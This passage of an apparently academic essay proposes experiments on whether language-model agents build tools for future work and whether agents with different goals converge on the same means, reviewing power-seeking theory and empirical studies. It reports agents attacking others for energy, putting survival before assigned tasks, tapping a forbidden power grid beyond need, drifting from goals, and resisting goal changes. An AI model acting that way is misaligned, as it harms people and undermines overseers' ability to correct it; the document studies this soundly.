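Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave a written version of the Horizon Task to GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 did better than people, falling short of the better machine by an average of 2.72 points per choice, compared with 3.24 for people. But the number of choices left had no detectable effect on its first free choice. It tended to pick whichever machine it had seen more often, perhaps because a model trained to predict text learns that a recently repeated phrase is likely to appear again.

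*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on a set of psychology experiments that included the Horizon Task. Of the seven well-known models it described in most detail, all but one scored higher than people, and most explored less. A model can therefore score well while ignoring the future. Similarly, an experimenter who recorded only how efficiently an agent completed twenty tasks could mistake good performance for evidence that the agent made tools with later tasks in mind.

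These results depended partly on the wording. The prompt for GPT-3 ended with "Machine", so the model had to name its choice immediately. Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, varied the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Letting a model reason before choosing improved its results, and under some prompts the models' choices improved over the six plays much as people's do. Improvement over the plays is weaker evidence of looking ahead than a difference in the first free choice, because an agent can also improve by seeing more payouts. Still, the prompt's effect is a good reason to try several wordings before concluding that a model ignores the future.

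Later models have also explored too little. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) told models how many queries they had and asked them to find the highest reward in a hidden landscape. In one task, the rewards lay along the branches of a tree. Some branches started well but stopped improving, while the ones that ended with the best rewards started badly. GPT-5 found a reward worth 58% of the maximum with 36 queries and 77% with 60. A simple program that picked branches partly at random reached 94% and 97%.

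GPT-5 may have improved because a longer search gave it more chances to find a good branch, rather than because it used the announced number to plan. Telling these apart would require comparing the first few queries of short and long searches, before the extra attempts could have any effect.

### Sixty problems and three tools

Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, came closer to testing how expected work affects tool-making. They told each model that 60 problems of eight types would arrive one at a time, and that it could commit to at most three types. Committing to a type earned a point for the current problem and for every later one of that type. Three types made up about 85% of the problems, but the models did not know which. On these sequences, it was better to pass on the first problem of each type and commit when the type came up again.

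The researchers presented the same sequences in four ways. In the simplest version, coloured balls replaced the problems, and the model chose whether to keep a colour. In the second, the problems were mathematical, and the model only had to claim a type. In the third, the model also had to write code with each claim, but it could earn points even if the code did not work. In the full version, the model wrote and ran real scripts. The table shows the percentage of each model's commitments that it made the first time it saw a type.

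| Model | Coloured balls | Claiming a type | Code required | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 33 | 99 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 29 | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 0 | 39 | 100 |

When the models had to write working scripts, they almost always wrote one at the first opportunity or not at all. (GPT-5.4-mini wrote no script in 13 of its 24 sequences.) Wang and Xu suspect that this is a habit from training, because coding models practise on unrelated problems with separate rewards, so a tool written for one problem never helps with the next. But task-bound tool-making would also explain the result in this full version well, since the models could seldom solve the current problem without a script.

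Building immediately was also a smaller mistake than it looks. The researchers calculated that if an agent knows only that there are eight types and assumes nothing about which are common, waiting for a type to appear twice before building earns an average of 37.0 points, and building immediately earns 36.7. Waiting was much better on the sequences they used (43.0 points against 34.6), but only because those sequences had a few very common types and always included a rare one near the start.

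A second experiment, using only Claude Haiku, is stronger evidence of habit. Wang and Xu charged up to 24 points per commitment, which made nearly all commitments unprofitable. In the coloured-ball version with three commitments allowed, the rate at which Haiku committed to a new colour on first sight fell from 23% when commitments were free to 6% at the highest price. When Haiku had to write code, the rate stayed at 97% or more. Even with the balls, the price mostly delayed unprofitable commitments, and Haiku lost an average of 33 points, not much better than the 39 it lost in the code version.

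Every model in these experiments expected 60 problems, so the results do not show whether models build more when they expect more work. They do show that a model can use information about the future in one setting and fail to use it when writing code. If an agent ignores the future in a tool-making experiment, the experimenter should give it the same decision in an abstract form, such as one with coloured balls. An agent that waits in the abstract version but not when writing code has probably failed to apply a skill it has.

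### Six versions of the same job

To carry the Horizon Task over to tools, an experimenter would give every agent the same first task, such as cleaning one address list, with the same budget for it. The agent then hears one of three announcements:

- Nothing follows.
- Twenty more address lists follow.
- Twenty unspecified tasks follow.

In half of each group's runs, the experimenter also tells the agent that its saved files will survive into later tasks, and in the other half that the folder will be wiped. This makes six versions of the experiment, and each run uses only one. In all six, the conversation restarts after every task, so saved files are the only way to carry anything forward. As in the Horizon Task, the main comparison covers only what the agent does before the second task begins.

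It helps to offer a choice between two tools. The narrow program from earlier handles only address lists, costs 40,000 tokens and saves 8,000 per use. Suppose a broad program handles many kinds of messy file, saves the same amount per use and costs 60,000. Suppose also that an agent facing unspecified tasks guesses that one of the twenty will be an address list and that ten, including that one, will involve messy files the broad program can handle. With the first task included, the expected savings in tokens are:

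| Announcement, with files kept | Narrow program | Broad program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing follows | −32,000 | −52,000 |
| Twenty more address lists | 128,000 | 108,000 |
| Twenty unspecified tasks | −24,000 | 28,000 |

If the experimenter wipes the folder, each program helps only with the first task, so the savings are those in the top row regardless of the announcement. Both programs take more tokens to build than they save on the first task. This is deliberate, because if a tool saved more than it took to build on that task alone, an agent would have reason to build it in all six versions, and task-bound tool-making would look the same as a habit.

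The four explanations then predict the following choices, provided the agent believes what it has heard and works out the costs correctly:

| Announcement | Saved files | Task-bound | Planned reuse | General accumulation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing follows | Kept | Neither | Neither | Neither | Usual tool |
| Nothing follows | Wiped | Neither | Neither | Neither | Usual tool |
| Twenty address lists | Kept | Neither | Narrow | Narrow | Usual tool |
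| Twenty address lists | Wiped | Neither | Neither | Neither | Usual tool |
| Twenty unspecified tasks | Kept | Neither | Neither | Broad | Usual tool |
| Twenty unspecified tasks | Wiped | Neither | Neither | Neither | Usual tool |

"Usual tool" means the program the agent habitually builds. It could be either of the two, and it should be the same in all six versions.

If agents build more when 20 address lists follow than when nothing follows, they are probably taking the future into account. But this increase doesn't distinguish planned reuse from general accumulation. Since address lists come next, an agent that wants to be capable of whatever comes next has the same reason to write the narrow program as an agent planning for address lists. Announcing 50 or 100 lists would only make the narrow program more worthwhile for both.

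An unspecified future distinguishes the two motives because the agent has no known kind of task to plan for. An agent that builds only for expected, familiar work should do the first list directly. An agent that values general capability has reason to put extra work into the broad program, even though the narrow one would be enough for the current task.

This depends on what the agent guesses about the unspecified tasks. An agent that has just cleaned an address list may expect many more. The narrow program breaks even at five uses, so it is worth writing if at least four of the next twenty tasks are address lists. An agent that expects mostly address lists should pick the narrow program, so its choice helps reveal its guess. The experimenter can also discourage this expectation by explaining that the tasks will come from several departments doing different kinds of work.

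### When agents doubt the announcement

An agent told that no tasks follow, or that exactly twenty do, may not believe it. If it suspects that more work will come anyway, it may build the broad program even when told that no tasks follow, and an experimenter could mistake this reasonable precaution for a habit. An agent that expects the session to end early has a reason to save its effort, even when told that twenty tasks follow.

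One remedy is to start with a few short practice rounds in which every announcement turns out to be true. These rounds should use different work, such as sorting photographs, so that the agent does not start the main tasks with a program for address lists. The experimenter should also deliver the twenty tasks after announcing them, and wipe the folder after saying it will be wiped. Luo and colleagues found a difference in the first game, so people seem to respond to the announced length without practice. It would be risky to assume the same of language models.

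The experimenter can also check what the agent expects by copying it just before it starts work and asking the copy how many tasks are coming and of what kind, which leaves the original undisturbed. If most copies still expect further work after being told that none follows, the announcement has failed, and the experimenter should not treat the building rate as evidence of what agents do when they expect no further work.

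An agent may also believe the announcement but give later work little weight. In people, *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links information-seeking in the Horizon Task to how strongly a person discounts future rewards. An experimenter can reduce this problem by telling the agent that it will be scored on the total tokens it uses across the session, with a token in the twentieth task counting as much as one in the first.

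### A later user

Even if the agent has no further tasks, the user may have some. An agent that expects the user to keep the folder could write the file-cleaning program as a favour, so writing it would be weak evidence that the agent wants to be more capable itself.

The experimenter should therefore specify who gets the files. In the main experiment, the user receives only the cleaned list, and only the agent can open the folder. The experimenter could tell an extra group of agents that the folder will go to the user and that they will never have access to it again. If these agents build as much as agents that keep their files, helpfulness explains the building at least as well as a wish for capability. If they build much less, an agent's own later access affects how much it builds.

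### Announcements that sound like hints

An agent told about twenty more address lists may take this as a suggestion to automate them, and act on it without working out whether a tool would be worth making. This is a concern because a short hint in the long-division experiment made the largest Qwen3.5 model far more likely to look for a tool.

The groups whose folders are wiped provide a control, because they hear the same announcement but cannot reuse anything. If b is the proportion of agents that build a tool, with subscripts for the fate of the files and the number of tasks that follow, the effect of useful future work is

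D = (b_kept,20 − b_kept,0) − (b_wiped,20 − b_wiped,0)

Suppose announcing twenty address lists raises the rate of tool-building from 10% to 60% when files survive, and from 10% to 25% when they are deleted. The second rise, of 15 points, cannot come from planned reuse and is probably due to the wording of the announcement. Subtracting it from the first rise, of 50 points, gives a D of 35 points. The experimenter should calculate D separately for the unspecified tasks, and for each of the narrow and broad programs.

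Telling an agent that its folder will be wiped can also be a hint not to build tools. To balance this, every agent should read a sentence of about the same length on what happens to its files, placed among routine details such as the file format and the token limit. In another version, the agent could learn from the practice rounds whether its files survive, without being told. Given what Loya and colleagues found, the experimenter should also run each version with several wordings and check that the pattern does not depend on one of them.

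### Short tests and long tasks

All of these tests are short compared with the work current agents can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models. METR calls this length a time horizon too, but it doesn't measure how much further work an agent expects.

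The newest result, 27 hours, is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that different assumptions changed the rate at which these lengths have been doubling by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the lengths themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the newest result, the true length could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

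Even the low estimate is long compared with the existing experiments. Participants in the Horizon Task look at most six choices ahead, and the models in *Failing to Explore* had at most 60 queries. Wang and Xu used 60 separate calculations and limited each session with working scripts to 300,000 tokens, which GPT-5.6 Sol reached in half of its sessions. A 27-hour project could include more than 300 five-minute chores.

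The amount of work ahead determines which tools are worth building. A tool that breaks even after 100 uses is a waste of effort over 20 tasks, but in a long project it could save three times the work that went into building it. An agent that doesn't build it in a short test may be judging correctly, and could still build many tools when it has weeks of work ahead. In a better experiment, agents would be told to expect 0, 20 or 300 further tasks and offered two tools, one that breaks even after 5 uses and one that breaks even after 100. If the tools do different parts of the work and the tasks call for both, an agent that plans for reuse should build only the first tool when it expects 20 tasks and both when it expects 300.

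## Changing the goal

The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with different final goals, so no experiment with a single goal can test it. If an agent builds a file-cleaning program while forecasting sales, that shows only that the program suits sales forecasts, no matter how many times the experiment is repeated with the same goal. An experimenter has to vary the goal, keep everything else the same, and see which tools the agent still builds.

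Several researchers have worked out what the thesis would mean for an agent with a random goal. They reached different answers, which affect which tools an experimenter should expect agents with different goals to share.

### Why options help with most goals

Much of the mathematical work builds on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which describes an environment as a set of states and the actions that move an agent between them. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent gets for being there. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward. Swapping the numbers among the states changes the agent's goal without changing the environment.

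Suppose an agent can go left to state A or right to a junction, and from the junction it can go on to B or C. It stays for good in whichever of these three states it reaches, and only the reward there matters. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best first move | Best first move if going right costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
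| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right | Right |

When going right carries no penalty, it is best in four of the six cases. Left can't be best in more than half the cases, because swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that makes left best into one that makes right best. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this symmetry argument for environments in which one branch contains a copy of another. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghosts is best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score, because a dead player can't reach any other state.

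Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward, over many possible goals, that an optimal agent could get from there. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. A junction with n exits has a power of n/(n + 1), so a second exit adds 1/6 but an eleventh adds only 1/132. If tools work like exits, an agent with a random goal has good reason to build the first few but much less reason to build the eleventh.

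Building a tool also carries a penalty, as in the last column of the table. If going right means building a tool with a penalty of 1.5 units of reward, going right is best in only two of the six cases. The symmetry argument fails here because swapping the rewards of A and B leaves the penalty where it was. The theorem therefore supports building tools that open up more outcomes if they carry no penalty, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should build them if they do.

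The proofs apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that such agents would accumulate resources, which is closer to collecting tools than avoiding a dead end is. They also describe an environment where the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the result to many agents that are not optimal, provided that changing some parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. For a language-model agent, the prompt could plausibly be that parameter. But if the agent writes the same program whatever the prompt, the prompt has not redirected what it builds, and the theorem does not explain why the agent builds it.

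Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. Thorstad argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals, since an agent with several goals may be unwilling to sacrifice the others. Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and most rearrangements of those values may never have been likely. For example, it isn't mere luck that someone who helps an old lady across the street lacks the opposite values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that some reward functions may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones.

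Thorstad's other objection is that the theorem's result depends on how a modeller counts options. Suppose the modeller replaces the single state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. The theorem now implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland, although little of substance has changed. Counting tools raises the same problem. Fifty nearly identical file converters count as fifty options, but they let an agent do little more than one converter would. An experimenter should therefore measure how general a tool is by the number of different goals it helps with.

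Thorstad mainly disputes the much stronger claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Experiments on file-cleaning programs can test whether agents with different goals pursue the same useful means at all, but they can't test that stronger claim.

### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds less convergence. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and treats her unknown desires as a random sample from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two acts, such as building a tool or not building it, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

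Biases appear when Sia has more than two options or makes several choices in a row. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Gallow measures how little it leaves to chance by

√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

This value is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely outcomes. For a randomly chosen set of desires, an act with a higher value is more likely to be either the best or the worst option. Since Sia picks the best option, she is somewhat more likely to pick that act. In tool-making, this favours a tested program over an experimental one. Gallow suspects that new technology usually leaves more to chance, in which case this bias makes Sia less likely to build it.

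Sia is also biased towards acts that give her more choices later. In Gallow's example, she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. With five prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so there is an 80% chance that she waits on the first day. A program that makes several later projects possible attracts her for a similar reason. But having more choices is different from having more power. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she gets the same choice again. With random desires, she leans towards playing because the safe option ends the game.

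Gallow finds that an agent is biased towards keeping its current desires, which matters when an experimenter changes its goal partway through. He finds no general bias towards technological innovation, resources or survival. Whether a tool is worthwhile depends on the decision the agent faces. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by developing advanced technology first.

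### Which of two tools gives more power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, and defends part of the thesis. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that a second offers and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve on every lottery in the second, whatever its goal, the agent is almost certain to choose the first and would accept a small enough risk to reach it.

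A program that the agent gets without using any resources and can freely ignore meets the weaker of these conditions. Extra money or computing power comes close to meeting the stronger one. But an agent that uses 40,000 tokens on a program can't use them for anything else, so it loses some options as it gains others. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

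The proof is easy to adapt to tools. Suppose a project has four possible results and the agent can make only one of two programs. A checker rules out one result of the agent's choice and leaves the other three equally likely. A booster gives one result of the agent's choice a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that accepts any result except one is certain to succeed with the checker and succeeds five times in six with the booster. An agent that accepts only one result succeeds one time in three with the checker and half the time with the booster. The better tool therefore depends on how many of the results the agent accepts.

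Agents with different goals may therefore choose different tools even if they all choose well. An experiment should include some goals that are easy to satisfy and some that are hard, because agents with one kind of goal might agree on tools while agents with the other kind do not. Tarsney makes an exception for nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, which would appeal to most agents whatever their goals. A folder of scripts gives an agent far less power than that.

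### Five goals and one archive

To test this on language-model agents, an experimenter could give each of them the archive of a nature reserve. It contains 300 files of bird sightings, shop sales and letters from donors, in a mixture of formats. The files, the token budget and the cost of building each tool are always the same, and every agent hears that the experimenter will erase everything at the end of the session. Its score depends on how well it achieves its goal and how few tokens it uses. Only the goal varies:

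- **Sales:** forecast next year's shop sales.
- **Birds:** catalogue every sighting by species.
- **Donors:** make a mailing list of everyone who has given money.
- **Date:** find the day the visitor centre opened, which is in the first file.
- **Display:** prepare the computer for a public exhibit, so that it can do nothing except show the original files.

The agent can build three tools. A reader turns all the file formats into plain text. A matcher recognises different spellings of the same name, such as a bird's or a donor's. A forecaster finds trends in monthly figures. The table shows which goals each tool serves:

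| Goal | Reader | Matcher | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Useful | No use | Useful |
| Birds | Useful | Useful | No use |
| Donors | Useful | Useful | No use |
| Date | No use | No use | No use |
| Display | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

The experimenter should measure these entries before the main experiment. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. A simple account is enough here. A tool promotes a goal if having it raises the agent's final score by more than building it lowers the score. The experimenter can test this by giving a finished copy of the tool to some agents but not others, comparing their final scores, and subtracting the score lost to building it.

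An agent can fully satisfy the goal Date almost at once. But like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it might keep checking its answer, and build a reader to look for a second mention of the opening day. To prevent this, the user should confirm that the answer is right, and the agent should lose points for every token it uses after that. An agent that still builds a reader then has no reason to do so under this goal.

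If the goal is to display the computer, extra capability would harm that goal, because each added program gives the computer something else it can do. The prompt should describe the exhibit and let the agent work out that adding programs would harm it, since a direct order to build nothing would only test whether the agent follows orders. The experimenter should record both what the agent builds and what it leaves behind, because it could build a program and delete it before finishing.

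Changing the prompt may not change the agent's final goal. A model trained to be helpful may aim to satisfy the user in all five groups and treat birds and sales as means to that end. If so, any tools the groups share come from agents with the same final goal, which is weaker evidence for the thesis than tools shared by agents with different final goals. Training separate copies of the model towards different goals would be a stronger test, though it could also change the copies' habits.

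Five goals is also a very small sample. Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all reason about goals in general, and an experimenter who picks five could easily pick five that need the same tool. It would be better to write a list of perhaps a hundred goals, select 20 or more at random, and publish the list before the first run. More goals are needed to test whether the pattern holds generally, because extra runs of the same goals only make the building rates for those goals more precise.

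### Measuring the overlap

For each goal g, let b_g(t) be the proportion of runs in which agents build tool t. The overlap between two goals, g and h, is

overlap(g, h) = Σ min(b_g(t), b_h(t)) / Σ max(b_g(t), b_h(t))

Both sums run over all the tools. The overlap is 0 if agents with the two goals never build the same tool and 1 if they build every tool equally often. If neither group builds anything, the overlap is undefined, and the experimenter should leave out that pair of goals and report it separately.

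The experimenter then calculates what the overlap would be if agents built exactly the tools that served their goals, by replacing each building rate with 1 for a useful tool and 0 for any other. Three tools serve Sales or Birds, but only the reader serves both, so their expected overlap is 1/3. Birds and Donors need the same two tools, so their expected overlap is 1. If agents build all three tools for both Sales and Birds, the measured overlap is 1, far more than the 1/3 that usefulness explains.

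High overlap is therefore evidence for instrumental convergence only if the goals call for the same tools. In this example, the thesis predicts that agents with the Sales, Birds and Donors goals will all build the reader, even though those goals are quite different. It gives no reason to expect all of them to build the forecaster.

The overlap can hide which tool is responsible, so the experimenter should also calculate a gap for each tool:

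gap(t) = average rate for goals that t serves − average rate for goals that it does not serve

Suppose agents build the matcher in 70% of runs for Birds and Donors and in 10% of runs for the other three goals. The gap is 60 points, so whether agents build the matcher depends largely on whether it is useful for their goal. If the rate for the other three goals is instead 65%, the gap is 5 points, and agents build the matcher almost regardless of their goal.

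To compare tools across goals, the experimenter should run every program on a standard set of files and classify it by what it can do. Comparing the code isn't enough, because two agents can write programs that do the same job with completely different code. Names can also mislead, since a program called "bird_reader" may read the sales records just as well.

### The nearest existing experiment

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, came closer to this design by varying the goal of agents that improve AI systems. Every run started with the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and the same very simple harness (the software around the model). The agent had ten rounds of up to three hours each to rewrite the harness, retrain the model or both. Its goal was to improve the system's reasoning, knowledge or ability to act through tools, or to improve the system in any direction the agent chose.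 The agent was either the system itself or an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

The table shows how many new versions of the harness each run had produced by the end.

| Goal | System improving itself | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Acting through tools | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 8 | 6 |

All 12 runs changed the harness, but this is weak evidence of convergence because the agent was told to make improvements in every run. GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost the same number of versions whatever its goal, as an agent that builds out of habit would. The self-improving system produced far more versions when its goal was to act through tools. It was also the only one to retrain the model, for reasoning and for knowledge. Version counts cannot show whether agents with different goals wrote the same code.

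The test scores suggest that some changes were useful beyond the goal that prompted them. When the self-improving system's goal was to act better through tools, its accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 53.3% to 70.0%, but it did not change when the goal was to improve its reasoning. With the knowledge goal, its score on short factual questions rose from 82% to 88%, while its score on difficult science questions fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. Each combination of goal and improver was run only once, so much of this could be due to chance.

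### Shared usefulness or shared training

Agents with different goals may also build the same tools because they learned from the same examples. Copies of a model have identical training, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same human writing and code. They may therefore share habits, such as starting every data project by writing a file reader.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) illustrates the problem with agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents compete for resources on a grid. The agents could move, share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt explained these rules and said that an agent without energy would die, but it did not tell them to survive. The agents still gathered energy, and in a separate test where energy was plentiful,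 GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to.

In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each model may have had as few as six trials.

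Energy is useful for almost anything an agent might want to do on the grid, so gathering it fits instrumental convergence. But Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. One of their results supports this. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The sentence did not change how useful energy was. It may have changed the goal the model inferred, or it may have led the model to draw on a different kind of story. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without the sentence.

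Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. GPT-4o complied in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it had to cross a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions. A refusal could show that an agent puts survival before its task. It could also serve the task, because the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would soon die, which would stop it from fetching the treasure.

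In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) told groups of four agents to survive for 13 turns while each lost one unit of power per turn. The agents could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which the prompt said supplied hospitals and homes. Because the prompt made survival the goal, taking power was part of the assigned task, so the results show little about what agents with other goals would do.

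The power that agents took beyond their needs is more informative. In two of the three versions, every agent started with enough power to survive all 13 turns, yet some models still tapped the forbidden grid. Across the 11 models, the number of taps ranged from almost none to 36 in a single simulation. The stated goal gave agents no reason to take the extra power unless they misjudged how much they needed. The same comparison works for tools, since a tool the goal doesn't call for is better evidence of a general tendency to build tools than one the goal does call for.

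Tools that help with only some goals can therefore show whether agents build the same tool because it is useful or because they learned to build it in training. The reader is a poor test because it helps with all three of the larger projects, so we would expect agents to build it for each under either explanation. The matcher is a better test because it helps with Birds and Donors but not with Sales. If agents build it because it is useful, they should build it only for Birds and Donors, but if they build it because programmers often write such programs, they should build it about equally often for all three.

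A model could still have learned to associate certain tools with certain words. It may write a matcher whenever a prompt mentions donors, because matchers often accompanied mailing lists in its training data. To rule this out, the experimenter can change the files and keep the prompts the same. In a second version of the archive, the product names in the sales records are spelled inconsistently and the bird names are all correct, so the matcher now helps with Sales but no longer with Birds. Agents should change what they build after looking at the files if they respond to usefulness, but not if they respond to the wording of the goal.

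### Agents with no goal

The thesis predicts nothing about what an agent without a goal will build, because such an agent has no use for means to an end. Tarsney's definition of a random goal excludes agents that value every outcome equally, because they effectively have no final goals. What an agent builds without an assignment can still reveal its habits and interests.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each without giving them a task. Each run lasted ten cycles. In every cycle, the agent could save notes to a permanent memory, read old ones, and send messages to a human operator. It ended each cycle by writing a private note, which it received at the start of the next one.

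Seven of the 18 runs turned into systematic projects. One GPT-5 agent built a system for managing personal knowledge, which counts as a tool in that the agent could reuse it. One o3 agent designed an algorithm based on ants' chemical trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code without running it. In four other runs, the agents experimented on their own thinking, for example by trying to predict their next action. In the remaining seven, they reflected on their own nature.

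The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's models produced projects, and all three runs with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. If a general need for capability were driving the agents, more of them should have built something useful. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training data and design.

The number of notes an agent stored was a poor indicator of whether it was building anything. The Opus agents stored the most, an average of 31.7 per run, but spent their time on questions about themselves. The o3 agents worked on projects in every run and stored an average of 10.7.

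The prompt also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so starting a project was partly a response to instructions. The agents couldn't run code, which made programs much less useful than usual. They also had nothing else to do with their cycles, so building didn't take any away from other work.

The nature reserve experiment could include a fairer version of this condition. Agents would have the same archive, token budget and ability to run code, but no assignment. The prompt wouldn't mention exploration and would tell them that they may stop whenever they like. Suppose agents build the matcher in 60% of these runs and in 65% of runs with the Sales goal, which the matcher doesn't help with. The similar rates would suggest that most of the matchers in the Sales group come from habit.

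Agents may also differ in what they do once they have enough resources. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed put once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. An experiment could compare the Date group, after it has found its answer, with the group that never had a goal. This would show whether agents become idle after finishing a task or return to their usual habits.

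### Switching the goal halfway

An experimenter can also change a single agent's goal partway through its work and see whether its tool-building changes too. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in which agents manage a simulated investment fund. An agent's main goal might be to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Its instructions tell it to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, and then to return to the main goal and sell its high-emission shares.

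Arike and colleagues score two kinds of failure by comparing each agent given a temporary goal with one that had the main goal throughout. The first score is how much less of its budget the agent puts into suitable stocks. If the comparison agent puts in 80% and the other agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2. The second score measures failure to sell, and is the extra fraction of the agent's portfolio still made up of holdings from the temporary goal. All four models drifted from the main goal to some degree, and they drifted further after spending longer on the temporary one.

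Both scores also apply to tools. Suppose an agent works towards the Sales goal for half of its budget and the user then replaces that goal with Birds. By then the agent probably has a reader and a forecaster. If it builds tools according to their usefulness, it should keep the reader, build a matcher and stop improving the forecaster. Further work on the forecaster corresponds to buying the wrong shares, and keeping it corresponds to failing to sell. The second score means little unless keeping a tool uses resources, such as the tokens needed to read the list of tools, because otherwise the agent has no reason to delete it.

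An agent that keeps working on the forecaster may be continuing a pattern. Arike and colleagues found evidence that drift is linked to models imitating what came earlier in a long conversation. The experimenter can check this by restarting the conversation at the switch for half of the agents, leaving them their files but not the record of their earlier work. If only the agents with the full record keep improving the forecaster, imitation is the likely cause.

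The experimenter also has to decide whether to announce the switch in advance. An agent that knows Birds is coming may build the matcher while still working on Sales. If its final goal is only to forecast sales, a tool for cataloguing birds is no use to it, and it may have a reason to prevent the switch, in line with the bias towards keeping current desires that Gallow found. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this last step in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. But if the agent's final goal is to satisfy the user, it has a good reason to prepare for both projects. An agent that builds the matcher early is therefore probably treating Sales and Birds as two jobs for the same user, and the experimenter should not count them as different final goals.

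## Offering tools that do not help with the current task

In the experiments with address lists and the nature reserve, agents have to build their own tools, so an agent that programs badly could look like one with no interest in tools. An experimenter can avoid this by selling finished tools and recording which ones the agent buys. Tools that don't help with the current task are the most informative to offer, because an agent that only wants to finish that task has no reason to buy them.

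### What makes a tool unnecessary

A tool can be useless for everything the agent will do, such as a converter for a file format that its only user doesn't use. Other tools are useless now but useful later, such as a trend finder for an agent that cleans addresses today and forecasts sales tomorrow. A tool can also be more powerful than the task needs. For example, a program that can edit every file on the computer can clean an address list, but a program that can edit only that list would be enough.

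An agent that pays for the format converter is probably acting out of habit or has made a mistake. If it pays for the trend finder, it is probably planning for later tasks. Choosing the stronger program is harder to interpret because that program does the current task, and the agent may just expect it to be more reliable.

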